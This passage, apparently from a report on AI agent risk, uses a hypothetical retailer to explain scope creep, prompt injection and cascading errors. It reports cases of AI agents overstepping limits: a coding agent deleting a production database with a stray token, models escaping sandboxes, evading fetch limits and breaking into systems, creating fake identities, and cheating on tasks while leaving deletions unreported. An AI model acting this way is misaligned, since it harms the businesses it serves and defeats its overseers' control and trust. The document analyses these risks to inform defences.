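Accounts differ on how the agent got the token. In the founder's version, which VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* also gives, the agent found it. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted a fully permission API token", according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The token belonged to PocketOS, which had created it to add and remove web domains, and it carried far more authority than that job needed. Cooper's description of the token's powers is therefore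 accurate, but "granted" misleadingly suggests that someone at PocketOS gave it to the agent, when nobody had supplied it for the staging task.

The three kinds of limit therefore differed. PocketOS intended the agent to work in staging, but the credentials it had for the task did not give it even that much access. After searching the files, it could reach every customer's live data.

The damage was serious but largely temporary. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports a 30-hour outage during which rental companies lost access to bookings and customer records. Crane at first believed that three months of reservations were permanently lost. But Railway also kept disaster backups. Its chief executive contacted Crane two days after the deletion, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Cooper added that the agent had called an old version of the delete command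 that lacked the delay Railway had built into newer versions. Railway has since patched the old version.

Much of the coverage dwelt on the agent's "confession". Asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote, "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch". This is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model generates such an explanation afterwards from the record of what it did, as it generates any other text. We would expect the explanation to sound plausible whether or not it was right. The list of rules is more informative, because it suggests that the agent's instructions banned destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. As with the police form, that ban existed only in the text given to the model, and Railway's system had no equivalent.

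### Working around an obstacle

The PocketOS agent could have stopped at the first error and asked someone. It may have continued because of the loop in which agents work. When a tool call fails, the software adds the error message to the text and the model produces another action. Unless the instructions or the software end the run, the error is just more information about what to try next.

When a step fails, people usually want an agent to try another way. For example, if a refund agent can't find an order by its number, it should search by the customer's email address. But some errors mean "this didn't work" and others mean "you may not do this", and the agent receives both as a line of text. If the payment system rejects a $140 refund because the limit is $100, an employee would probably realise that the limit exists for a reason. An agent may instead split the refund into two $70 payments,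 which the system would accept because it checks each payment separately.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October account that includes the police tip, describes several such cases. In some, Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In others, it used URL shortening services to avoid limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A shortened address leads to the same page as the original, so a limit that checks only the address as written can miss it. Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, which Anthropic notified.

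Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders can't check that judgement for most of the cases, because Anthropic withheld details and the names of the organisations, partly at their request. The company did take the problem seriously enough to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

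Much more serious cases came from cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, which required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model was meant to stay within that network, but AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. The safeguards that Anthropic applies to generally released models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that, among other methods, the model created fake online identities as part of an attempt to persuade a developer to approve malicious code.

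Other companies' models did similar things that summer. TechTarget lists two OpenAI models that escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. They then broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, to get the answers to a test. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found an internet connection that its testers had left open by mistake and used it to look for the answers online.

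A retailer may not learn much from these tests, since nobody asks a refund agent to attack a network. Anthropic accepts that Claude's actions in its own earlier incidents were misaligned, but considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also notes that the models were trying to solve the exercise they had been given throughout, and in some cases tried to end the task. This is some reassurance about break-ins, but less about workarounds in general, because the October cases include internal use as well as tests, and PocketOS was a paying customer with a routine job.

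### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

The refund agent's model receives the retailer's rules and the customer's email in the same text. If the email contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may act on it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the text is in a web page, document or email that the agent reads while working.

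The payment system can't detect that a stranger's text led to the request, because it comes from the refund agent's own account and the amount is within the agent's limit. The stranger is in effect using the agent's permissions. At the returns desk, the text could also reach the refund agent indirectly, through the intake agent's summary of an email.

Coding agents are especially exposed because they can run programs. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code when the user had only asked it to summarise a web page. At its most effective, the attack worked in 80% of attempts. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed, which leaves customers to decide what their coding agents may run after reading an unvetted page.

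A larger but older set of figures comes from a public contest in March and April 2025, organised by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, and hosted by AISI. The Decoder reported that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, and that more than 62,000 attacks, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Every system they attacked broke its own rules at some point. An attacker can also send more than one email. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance, 20 attempts would give about even odds of at least one success. This calculation shows only how a low rate adds up, because real attackers learn from failures, so their attempts aren't independent, and today's models differ from those of early 2025.

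In one successful attack, an agent retrieved another patient's medical record. This kind of harm can occur when an agent's account can open every patient's file but the agent should open only the file of the person it is dealing with. The refund agent has the same weakness. Its account must be able to read any order, because any customer might make a claim, but its intended scope for each claim is one customer's order. Ordinary account permissions rarely change from one customer to the next.

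### Growth after approval

An agent's job can also expand gradually, without anyone attacking it. Suppose the retailer assesses the refund agent in January, when it only pays refunds. In March the service team finds that it can correct addresses and starts sending it address changes. In May the finance team raises the payment limit to $250 for a sale and forgets to lower it afterwards. In July a developer gives the agent a tool for messaging couriers. Each change saves someone time and seems too small to justify a new assessment. By autumn the agent can send a parcel to a new address and also refund its price, a combination that a fraudster could exploit, but the only assessment on file dates from when the agent only paid refunds.

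An agent's intended scope has to be in writing, with a date and someone's approval. Otherwise, managers might say they intended everything the agent does, since they asked for it. If the intended scope is whatever managers currently let the agent do, scope creep over time is impossible by definition, and nobody has a reason to review their requests in combination.

Some agents can help expand their own scope. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (2026)* uses the term "mis-evolution" for what can go wrong as agents expand their own memory and sets of tools. For example, the refund agent might change the name on a claim to resolve a mismatch, then store a note that this works. Later runs would start with that note, and the workaround would become routine.

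An agent's reach can grow even if the agent doesn't change, for example when someone pastes a password into a record it can read or a supplier adds a function to a system it can already call. PocketOS's token was this kind of hazard. The company had created it for one narrow purpose, and it became dangerous once an agent was working among files that included it.

There is much less public evidence for gradual growth than for the other routes. That may be due more to how companies discover it than to how rare it is. When an agent deletes a database, the damage is sudden and an angry founder may publicise it. A company that discovers in an annual review that an agent has three jobs instead of one will correct the paperwork and has no reason to tell anyone.

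### How often agents overstep

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

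Cheating rates varied widely between models, from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from the same company also differed widely. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A retailer that chose its refund agent's model on price alone could end up with a very different level of risk from a competitor whose agent has the same tools and permissions.

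Cheating only partly overlaps with overstepping, though. According to Faisal, an agent cheats in the test if it tampers with whatever scores its work, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should not cross. Only crossing a boundary is clearly scope creep. If the retailer judged the refund agent by the number of claims it closed, and the agent closed claims without paying them, it would be cheating with actions that are part of its job. Other cases are both cheating and scope creep. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

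Agents can also overstep without cheating. The PocketOS agent had no score to inflate and seems to have been trying to finish its task, and the false police tip didn't fool a grader. So a model may leave its intended scope more or less often than it cheats. Its cheating rate is probably still worth knowing, because an owner has little reason to expect restraint elsewhere from an agent that takes improper shortcuts in tests. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) presents the results as a warning about settings where more is at stake. Nobody has yet shown how closely the rates of cheating and overstepping are correlated in real workplaces.

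UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses a measure closer to what an assessor needs. AISI counts a model as cheating when the model goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI used another language model to read each run's reasoning and actions, and checked that monitor against examples of cheating that people had found. Since the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its results as lower bounds.

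Even a careful definition of cheating doesn't transfer directly from a test to a business. NIST, the US standards agency, counts it as cheating when an agent solves a test problem with information it was not meant to have. Looking up the solution online spoils a test, but it may be sensible at work, where whether it counts as overstepping depends on what the organisation has ruled out.

Figures from real use look far lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in under 0.01% of completions. Subagents, the helpers an agent starts, gained wider permissions at a rate also under 0.01%. A completion is a single output, whereas Gray Swan counts whole runs, which can contain dozens of outputs. If the refund agent needed five outputs per claim, it would produce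 10,000 outputs a day, and at a rate just under 0.01% it would circumvent a restriction almost once a day.

The same summary contains much higher numbers from tests of destructive behaviour in coding work: 18–25% for Mythos Preview and 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. In those tests the evaluators wrote the opening of the model's output, so the numbers measure how the model continues from a chosen starting point, not how often it gets there by itself.

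The choice of cases to count can change a rate by a factor of thousands. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude broke into real companies' systems, or about one in 47,000. In AISI's exercise, the rate of unsanctioned actions was more than one in five. AISI's runs all had internet access and a difficult target, and AISI counted more kinds of action than break-ins. The retailer could learn little about refunds from either rate.

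### Are these ordinary access-control errors?

Many security specialists would say that most of this is familiar. In their view, someone issued a token with too many permissions, left a network open or put the backups in the wrong place, and an agent happened to run into the mistake. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos about the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, argues that the main issue was containment and that security fundamentals three decades old still determine the outcome.

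For excessive permissions and stray credentials, this is largely right. PocketOS would have kept its database if the token had worked only for web domains, and would have recovered within the hour if it had held usable backups itself. Least privilege, the practice of giving an account only the rights its job needs, is much older than language models. Anthropic's own checks lend the argument some support. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations for models that had broken out of its test environments. It found none that had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources, but it found various configuration mistakes that models had made use of.

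The objection is weaker when the agent needs the permission. The refund agent has to be able to pay refunds, and no access control can detect whether a line hidden in an email prompted a payment. The false police tip passed through no access control, because the police want strangers to be able to use the form. Delegation makes the problem harder, because one agent's permitted request can trigger another agent's permitted action. Researchers have begun to study this experimentally.

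Agents also increase the risk by searching for other credentials when theirs don't work. An ordinary program would stop and display an error. An employee might search too, but would probably ask a colleague first and would hesitate before deleting anything. A token with excessive permissions can sit harmlessly in a forgotten file for years because nobody has a reason to open it. An agent that reads through files whenever it gets stuck makes that token far more likely to cause harm. The company can still use McKerchar's fundamentals to fix the token, but an assessor who relied on the company's past experience would underestimate the danger.

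Better information is not always enough to make an agent stop. When Anthropic edited the record of one of its incidents to make the target look more plainly real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. A closed network would have prevented the damage, as McKerchar would expect. But an investigation that ended with the open network would have missed that the model may take offensive actions even when it recognises this risk. Users would want to know this, because the same behaviour could cause harm again through an opening nobody has found yet. OpenAI's models got out through a vulnerability that was unknown at the time, so a correct configuration would not necessarily have contained them.

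### Which cases become public

Published cases are likely to overrepresent dramatic failures and underrepresent slow ones, since a sudden deletion makes a better story than 300 slightly wrong customer records. They also depend on someone choosing to disclose them. The PocketOS incident is public because the company's founder wrote about it online, and the police form incident is public because Anthropic published an investigation. A developer that searches its records and reports what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search, and companies that use agents have even less reason to publish their mistakes.

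The filter also lets through cases that aren't real. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had wiped the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. The story spread quickly in English through articles such as *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. It looked like a textbook case of excessive permissions causing clear harm, since the broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

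TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the show by mistake, with no AI involved, and that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the series again. Priestley (2026) reported the correction on 19 October in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4 isn't a neutral party, since it was investigating the loss of its own programme, but its programme director spoke on the record and Aftonbladet's sources did not. The case should not count as evidence about agents, although a list compiled from that week's headlines would have included it.

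This is a reason to be careful with the largest count available. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera is a security company that sells Agent Guardian and another product for protecting AI systems while they run, so it benefits if customers find the number alarming. The count may still be right, but we can't tell from it whether agents are dangerous or remarkably safe without knowing how many agents were running and how many failures stayed private, and nobody knows either figure. The count also excludes cases caused by planted instructions, because those involve an attacker.

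Such a collection is more useful for identifying failure modes than for estimating how likely they are. The retailer could check each case to see whether any of its four agents holds a similar permission or could find a similar token. It would still miss failures that nobody has noticed. The police tip could easily have gone unnoticed, since it sat in the department's spam for more than two months before Anthropic found it.

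## How does one error spread through connected agents and systems?

The PocketOS agent itself deleted the database, with a credential it should never have used. At the returns desk, an error could do just as much damage even if every agent stayed within its intended scope. If the reporting agent writes a wrong daily figure, the stock agent can order far too many kettles by following its instructions.

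Reid and colleagues give the example of an invented manufacturer with four agents in its supply chain:

1. A forecasting agent analyses the market well but misreads a bar chart in a sales report, taking "10.5K units" of one product for "105K".
2. A procurement agent calculates the materials for 105,000 units and places rush orders at a premium.
3. A production agent receives the forecast and the confirmation that materials are coming. It rearranges the factory's schedule, moves workers from other products and books overtime.
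4. A logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks, and extra warehouse space in three states.

By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions to unnecessary materials and disrupted its profitable products. Only the forecasting agent misread anything. The procurement agent ordered the right materials for 105,000 units, so a test of that agent alone would find nothing wrong. The production agent had two pieces of information that agreed, the forecast and the incoming materials, but the company had ordered the materials because of the forecast, so they were no evidence that the forecast was right.

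### The first error

The error that starts a cascade is hard to anticipate because language models have uneven abilities. Reid and colleagues note that a model may solve expert programming problems and then fail at a basic web page. A small change in wording can alter its output, and random sampling can make it fail on a request it handled correctly the day before.

Sometimes an error starts outside the language model. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, using Anthropic's Claude to read and annotate each run in full. They also searched a public collection of failed runs with an ordinary program. In 26 of the 58 runs by hand-built agent teams, a supplier's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. If another agent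 had been waiting for that answer, it would have arrived in the same form as a genuine result.

Even rare errors add up over a long job. If a job takes 20 steps and each is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one job in five contains an error. This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody repairs errors. If later steps repaired half the errors, each step would in effect be 99.5% reliable, and about 90% of jobs would succeed. If errors came in clusters, perhaps because one confusing email caused several at once, more than 82% of jobs would have no errors.

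Wang and colleagues found that the first error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and that the median gap between that error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Someone who investigates a failure by looking at the last few steps will therefore often miss the first error. At the returns desk, they might blame the stock agent for an order when the mistake was in how the refund agent recorded its payments.

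### Why the next agent accepts it

An agent that receives an earlier result as text in its input often has nothing to compare it with. Reid and colleagues expect a human coworker to question a dubious number, while an agent typically treats it as a valid starting point.

*AgentCheck* (2026) presents a system that tests agents by intercepting and changing the results their tools return. The tests covered five agent configurations, with ten cases for each type of fault. When a tool visibly failed, agents passed between 8.6 and 10 of the ten cases on average. When the tool returned wrong data, they passed only 4.2 to 5.2. A wrong number in the right format is harder to notice than an error message. Some of the configurations used small models, so a strong current model might do better on both kinds of fault.

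Agents can also overlook evidence they already have. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, although two of the results it had received showed what had gone wrong.

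In 72% of the annotated runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. These figures describe only failed runs. If an agent corrects a mistake, the run will probably succeed and never enter such a collection, so agents in general may ignore contrary evidence much less often than 88% of the time.

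Adding an agent to check the work may not stop an error from spreading, because its checks can be too shallow. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that verifying agents often made only superficial checks, such as whether a program compiled. A checking agent at the returns desk could likewise confirm that the daily report had a number in every field without comparing any of the numbers with the payment system.

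### When several agents depend on one result

An error can spread faster when several agents or systems read the same result. Suppose that each fault feeds k dependents, and that each dependent accepts it with probability a. One fault then causes on average R = k × a further faults. Each of those causes R more, so the expected total, including the first fault, is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. With three dependents:

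| Chance of acceptance (a) | R | Expected total of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | No finite average |

Raising the chance of acceptance from 20% to 30% quadruples the expected damage. The average is also misleading, because a few very large cascades bring it up to ten. At 30% acceptance, about a third of first errors do not spread, because all three dependents reject them, and about half of all first errors cause at most one further fault. A company could see a long series of small errors and wrongly conclude that its agents contain errors well.

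When R is above 1, an error can keep spreading without limit, but with a at 0.4, about 56% of first errors would still die out by chance. The calculation assumes that every fault has the same number of dependents, that they accept it independently, that nobody repairs anything and that the network never runs out of new dependents. A network of four agents would run out almost immediately, but the orders, payments and records that follow from an error also count as faults, and there can be thousands of those.

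In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this spread in six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. The notice reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, including in some teams that had a reviewer. It advanced one agent at a time in chains and spread almost immediately where every agent could read the others' messages.

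In teams with a coordinator, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. Xie and colleagues tested this in two frameworks, and in both, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent. An error that began with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because it had to get past the coordinator first. The returns desk has no coordinator, but any agent whose output many others read is in a similar position. If the finance team and the website also started using the daily figures, the reporting agent would become the most dangerous place for an error to begin.

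Xie and colleagues also fitted an equation borrowed from models of contagion. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the error in round t:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − ∏(1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. β is the chance that one such agent passes the error on in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. The first term covers agents that keep an error they already had, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. A small error tends to grow at first if βρ is greater than δ. Here ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly the connections can amplify an error that circulates through them. For four agents that all read one another, ρ is 3. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the condition for growth is never met, although an error can still travel to the last agent.

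The fitted values of β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92. Even the lowest would put R above 1 for an agent with three dependents. δ was never above 0.025, meaning agents almost never dropped the error once they had it. The β values are probably too high for ordinary mistakes, because the false notice was in an agent's instructions, which models learn to follow. An agent may be more doubtful about an odd number in a message from another agent.

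### When outputs return as inputs

An error can also grow if agents treat its effects as new information. Suppose the reporting agent counts the stock agent's orders as a sign of demand. A mistaken order for 300 kettles then raises the next day's demand figure by 300. If the stock agent orders one kettle for every two added to the figure, the mistaken orders fall from 300 to 150 to 75 and so on, and their total approaches 600. If it orders 1.1 kettles for each one added, to keep a safety margin, the mistaken orders grow by 10% a day until someone stops them.

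Neither agent has to malfunction for this to happen. It can be reasonable to count orders as demand or to order a safety margin, but combining the two causes the problem. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which argues that autonomous systems need human judgement, similarly says that feedback loops can be hidden and that accidents can come from interactions among components that all work as designed.

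Loops can also correct errors when they send work back to be checked, rather than treating an agent's own output as fresh evidence. For example, if the stock agent had to send each large order back to the reporting agent for comparison with actual sales, that check could stop the mistaken order for 300 kettles.

An assessor can partly predict how a network of agents will respond to an error. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into six arrangements of agents built on Qwen models and compared each run with an undisturbed one on the same question. They measured how each agent changed the errors it received, and combined these measurements to predict how strongly the whole system would respond. Their predictions ranked the test conditions fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47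 for a simpler statistical method. Tests of single agents can therefore help predict a cascade if the assessor also has an accurate map of the connections.

Delay makes any of these errors harder to correct. Xie and colleagues intervened at different times in a team of agents developing software and counted the rounds of work that already contained the error. On average, there were 1.0 such rounds when they intervened at step 2 and 3.9 when they intervened at step 6. By step 6, other agents had written plans, code and tests that were consistent with the error.

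### Errors in memory and records

Stopping an agent does not remove an error it has already stored. A wrong note in its memory can still affect later runs, and a wrong address in the customer database can reach conventional systems, such as the program that prints parcel labels.

Resetting the agent is often not enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's own state to just before the first error would have been sufficient in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again after the reset.

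A reset can do new damage because it does not reverse what happened in other systems. If the retailer restored the refund agent to yesterday's state, the agent might pay yesterday's refunds a second time. Conventional software prevents this by giving each request a key and rejecting repeated keys. But an agent writes its request afresh, so the wording or details may differ, and a key derived from them may not match the original. The retailer would be safer if the payment system allowed only one refund per order.

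### When agents fail together

Agents can also make the same mistake without passing it to one another. In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because they share a weakness. Reid and colleagues call this "monoculture collapse" when the weakness comes from using similar language models. In their example, a bank uses five agents based on one model to detect fraud. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the model consistently misclassifies, so all five agents miss the fraud. The bank is confident that the transactions are legitimate because the five agents agree.

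Suppose the retailer has two agents review refunds, and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, 10% × 10%, or 1%, of wrong refunds get past both. If instead 30% of each agent's misses come from a cause that affects both, that cause alone lets through 3% of wrong refunds. The agents' other misses, 7% each, overlap by chance on about another 0.5%, so about 3.5% get through in total.

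Of 1,000 wrong refunds, the pair would miss about 35 instead of 10. A third independent reviewer would cut the 10 to 1, but a third reviewer with the same weakness would cut the 35 only to about 30. The 30% is an assumption. The retailer would have to estimate its own figure by giving the reviewers cases with known answers and counting how often they fail together.

Studies of language models confirm that their errors overlap. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong, and on one of these they all chose the same wrong answer out of nine. On six more, 36 of the 37 agreed on a wrong answer.

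Buying the reviewer from another supplier should help, but perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models agreed when both were wrong. In the largest dataset, which covered 349 models, having the same developer was associated with only about 7 percentage points more agreement. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so although a better model should make fewer mistakes, a second good model may be less likely to catch those that remain.

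A common-cause failure can look like a cascade because several agents go wrong at about the same time. The retailer could stop a cascade by cutting the connection between two agents, but that would not fix a weakness they share.

### Other ways connected agents fail

Reid and colleagues list six failure modes for groups of agents that one organisation controls. The first is the cascade that began with the misread chart, and another is monoculture collapse. The other four can start a cascade or make one worse.

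| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication failure | Agents lose or misread information when they pass it on. | One agent reports that an electrical substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. Another announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. | One agent on a marketing panel favours social media, and the others drop better ideas. |
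| Poor modelling of other agents | An agent doesn't allow for what others know or will do. | One agent orders a large stock of games consoles while another raises their price by 250%, so few of them sell. |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue separate goals that conflict. | The refund agent pays doubtful claims because managers judge it on speed, and the retailer loses money. |

Conformity is a particular problem for reviews, because discussion can remove the disagreement that made several agents useful. In a worked case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents criticised one another's forecasts, and the group abandoned a correct minority view. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that better models may make this worse. It reports that large models reached almost complete agreement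 and corrected few errors, while smaller ones stayed more independent. This may be partly because a more capable model gives more persuasive reasons for a wrong answer.

Cemri and colleagues classified records of 1,642 agent runs from seven frameworks into 14 failure modes, grouped under poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. The systems they tested failed on between 41% and 86.7% of tasks. Those rates are now out of date because the models were from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, but the failure modes are still useful as a checklist.

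The checklist omits some failures that could affect the returns desk. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied agents with a common coordinator and workspace. Agents that keep private information can fail in other ways. An agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs, or may delegate a task and then not use the result. The retailer's four agents are closer to this second arrangement because they have no coordinator.

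### Whether more agents mean more errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four designs of agent team. It tested 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and keeping the tools, instructions and computing budgets the same.

Kim and colleagues reported error amplification of 17.2 times for agents that worked separately, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. The rate of failed tasks rose much less, to roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate. The separate agents exchanged no messages, so one agent's error could not spread to another. It reached the final answer because the system joined the agents' outputs without comparing them. Once the researchers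 accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification had no statistically significant effect of its own on success.

The effect of adding agents depended heavily on the task. A coordinated team did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could research different topics at the same time. Agents working separately did 70% worse than a single agent at a planning game in which each step depended on the one before. Across all teams and tasks, performance fell by an average of 0.3%.

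Teams of agents that checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. But in the most complicated design, which combined a coordinator with direct messages between workers, numerical errors became more common as rounding mistakes passed from agent to agent. To judge the risk, a retailer therefore needs to know whether each handoff includes a real check, not just how many agents it has.

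### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Fast automated damage is much older than AI agents. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, began a series of accidental trades that cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the stock market, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened:

1. Knight wrote new code for its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.
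2. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work.
3. When the market opened, orders with the switch on activated the old function on the eighth server. Because of a change Knight had made in 2005, that function no longer stopped when an order was complete.
4. The server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.
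5. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This activated the old function on them as well.

Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute. It had information that could have prevented or limited the loss, but this did not reach anyone or anything that could act on it. Another part of its system had detected that the orders were complete, but the router did not receive this information. From about 8 a.m., a program sent staff 97 emails that named the disused function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. A circuit breaker, which halts a system when its activity passes a set limit, could have stopped the trading early.

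Knight had also assessed its controls the year before. Staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Then, in October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that system without checking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. In October 2013, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges over its inadequate safeguards.

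### What agents add

Speed, large volumes and missing limits were risks before agents existed, and the retailer can guard against them with methods that would have helped Knight. For example, it could compare the number of kettles the stock agent orders with the number customers returned.

Agents make errors harder to trace. Knight's router repeated one wrong action, so anyone could have reproduced it by sending another order with the same switch on, but an agent might not repeat its mistake when someone reruns the case. Xie and colleagues add that the meaning of an error can shift as agents restate it, so a search for the original wording may miss later versions. Agents can also create new routes for an error to spread while they work, for instance by writing to a record that another agent happens to read.

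Agents can also build on an error. The stock agent might explain a mistaken order by citing a trend in kettle sales, so the next agent would receive a reason as well as a number. A conventional program would pass on only the number, which a person might find easier to question.

However, agents can notice problems that conventional software can't. Knight's router couldn't understand 97 emails about a disused function, whereas an agent could read them and might recognise the danger. But noticing a problem isn't enough by itself. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents or tools sometimes flagged the problem, but the error remained. An agent that notices a suspicious figure also needs a way to stop the order, or a person who will respond in time.

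### How much evidence comes from real use

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, and researchers planted many of the errors themselves. These experiments show how far an error spreads once it exists, but not how often cascading failures happen. The Knight failure involved no AI agents, and the PocketOS deletion involved only one. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists cascading failures as a category of risk for agents, but that doesn't show how often they happen either.

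This is a good reason not to quote a frequency for cascades, but a weaker reason to ignore them, because documented cases could be scarce even if the risk were substantial. The McKinsey and Bank of England surveys suggest that agents are still uncommon in any given part of a business and rarely have much autonomy. Where employees still pass work between agents, they may be catching errors that would otherwise spread. A company loses that protection when it connects the agents directly, so its past record may be a poor guide to its future risk.

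Companies may also record cascades as other kinds of problem. The retailer's warehouse team would probably log 3,000 unwanted kettles as a bad stock order and not investigate the cause. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) says that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous for researchers to wait for in live systems, so researchers introduce the faults deliberately.

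*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents with agents in live use, including runaway loops and agents that retried a failed action without limit. These cases show that repeated errors already cause trouble outside laboratories, but they are weaker evidence about errors that pass between agents, because a single agent can get stuck in a loop.

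## Can agents that each keep to their own limits break a shared rule?

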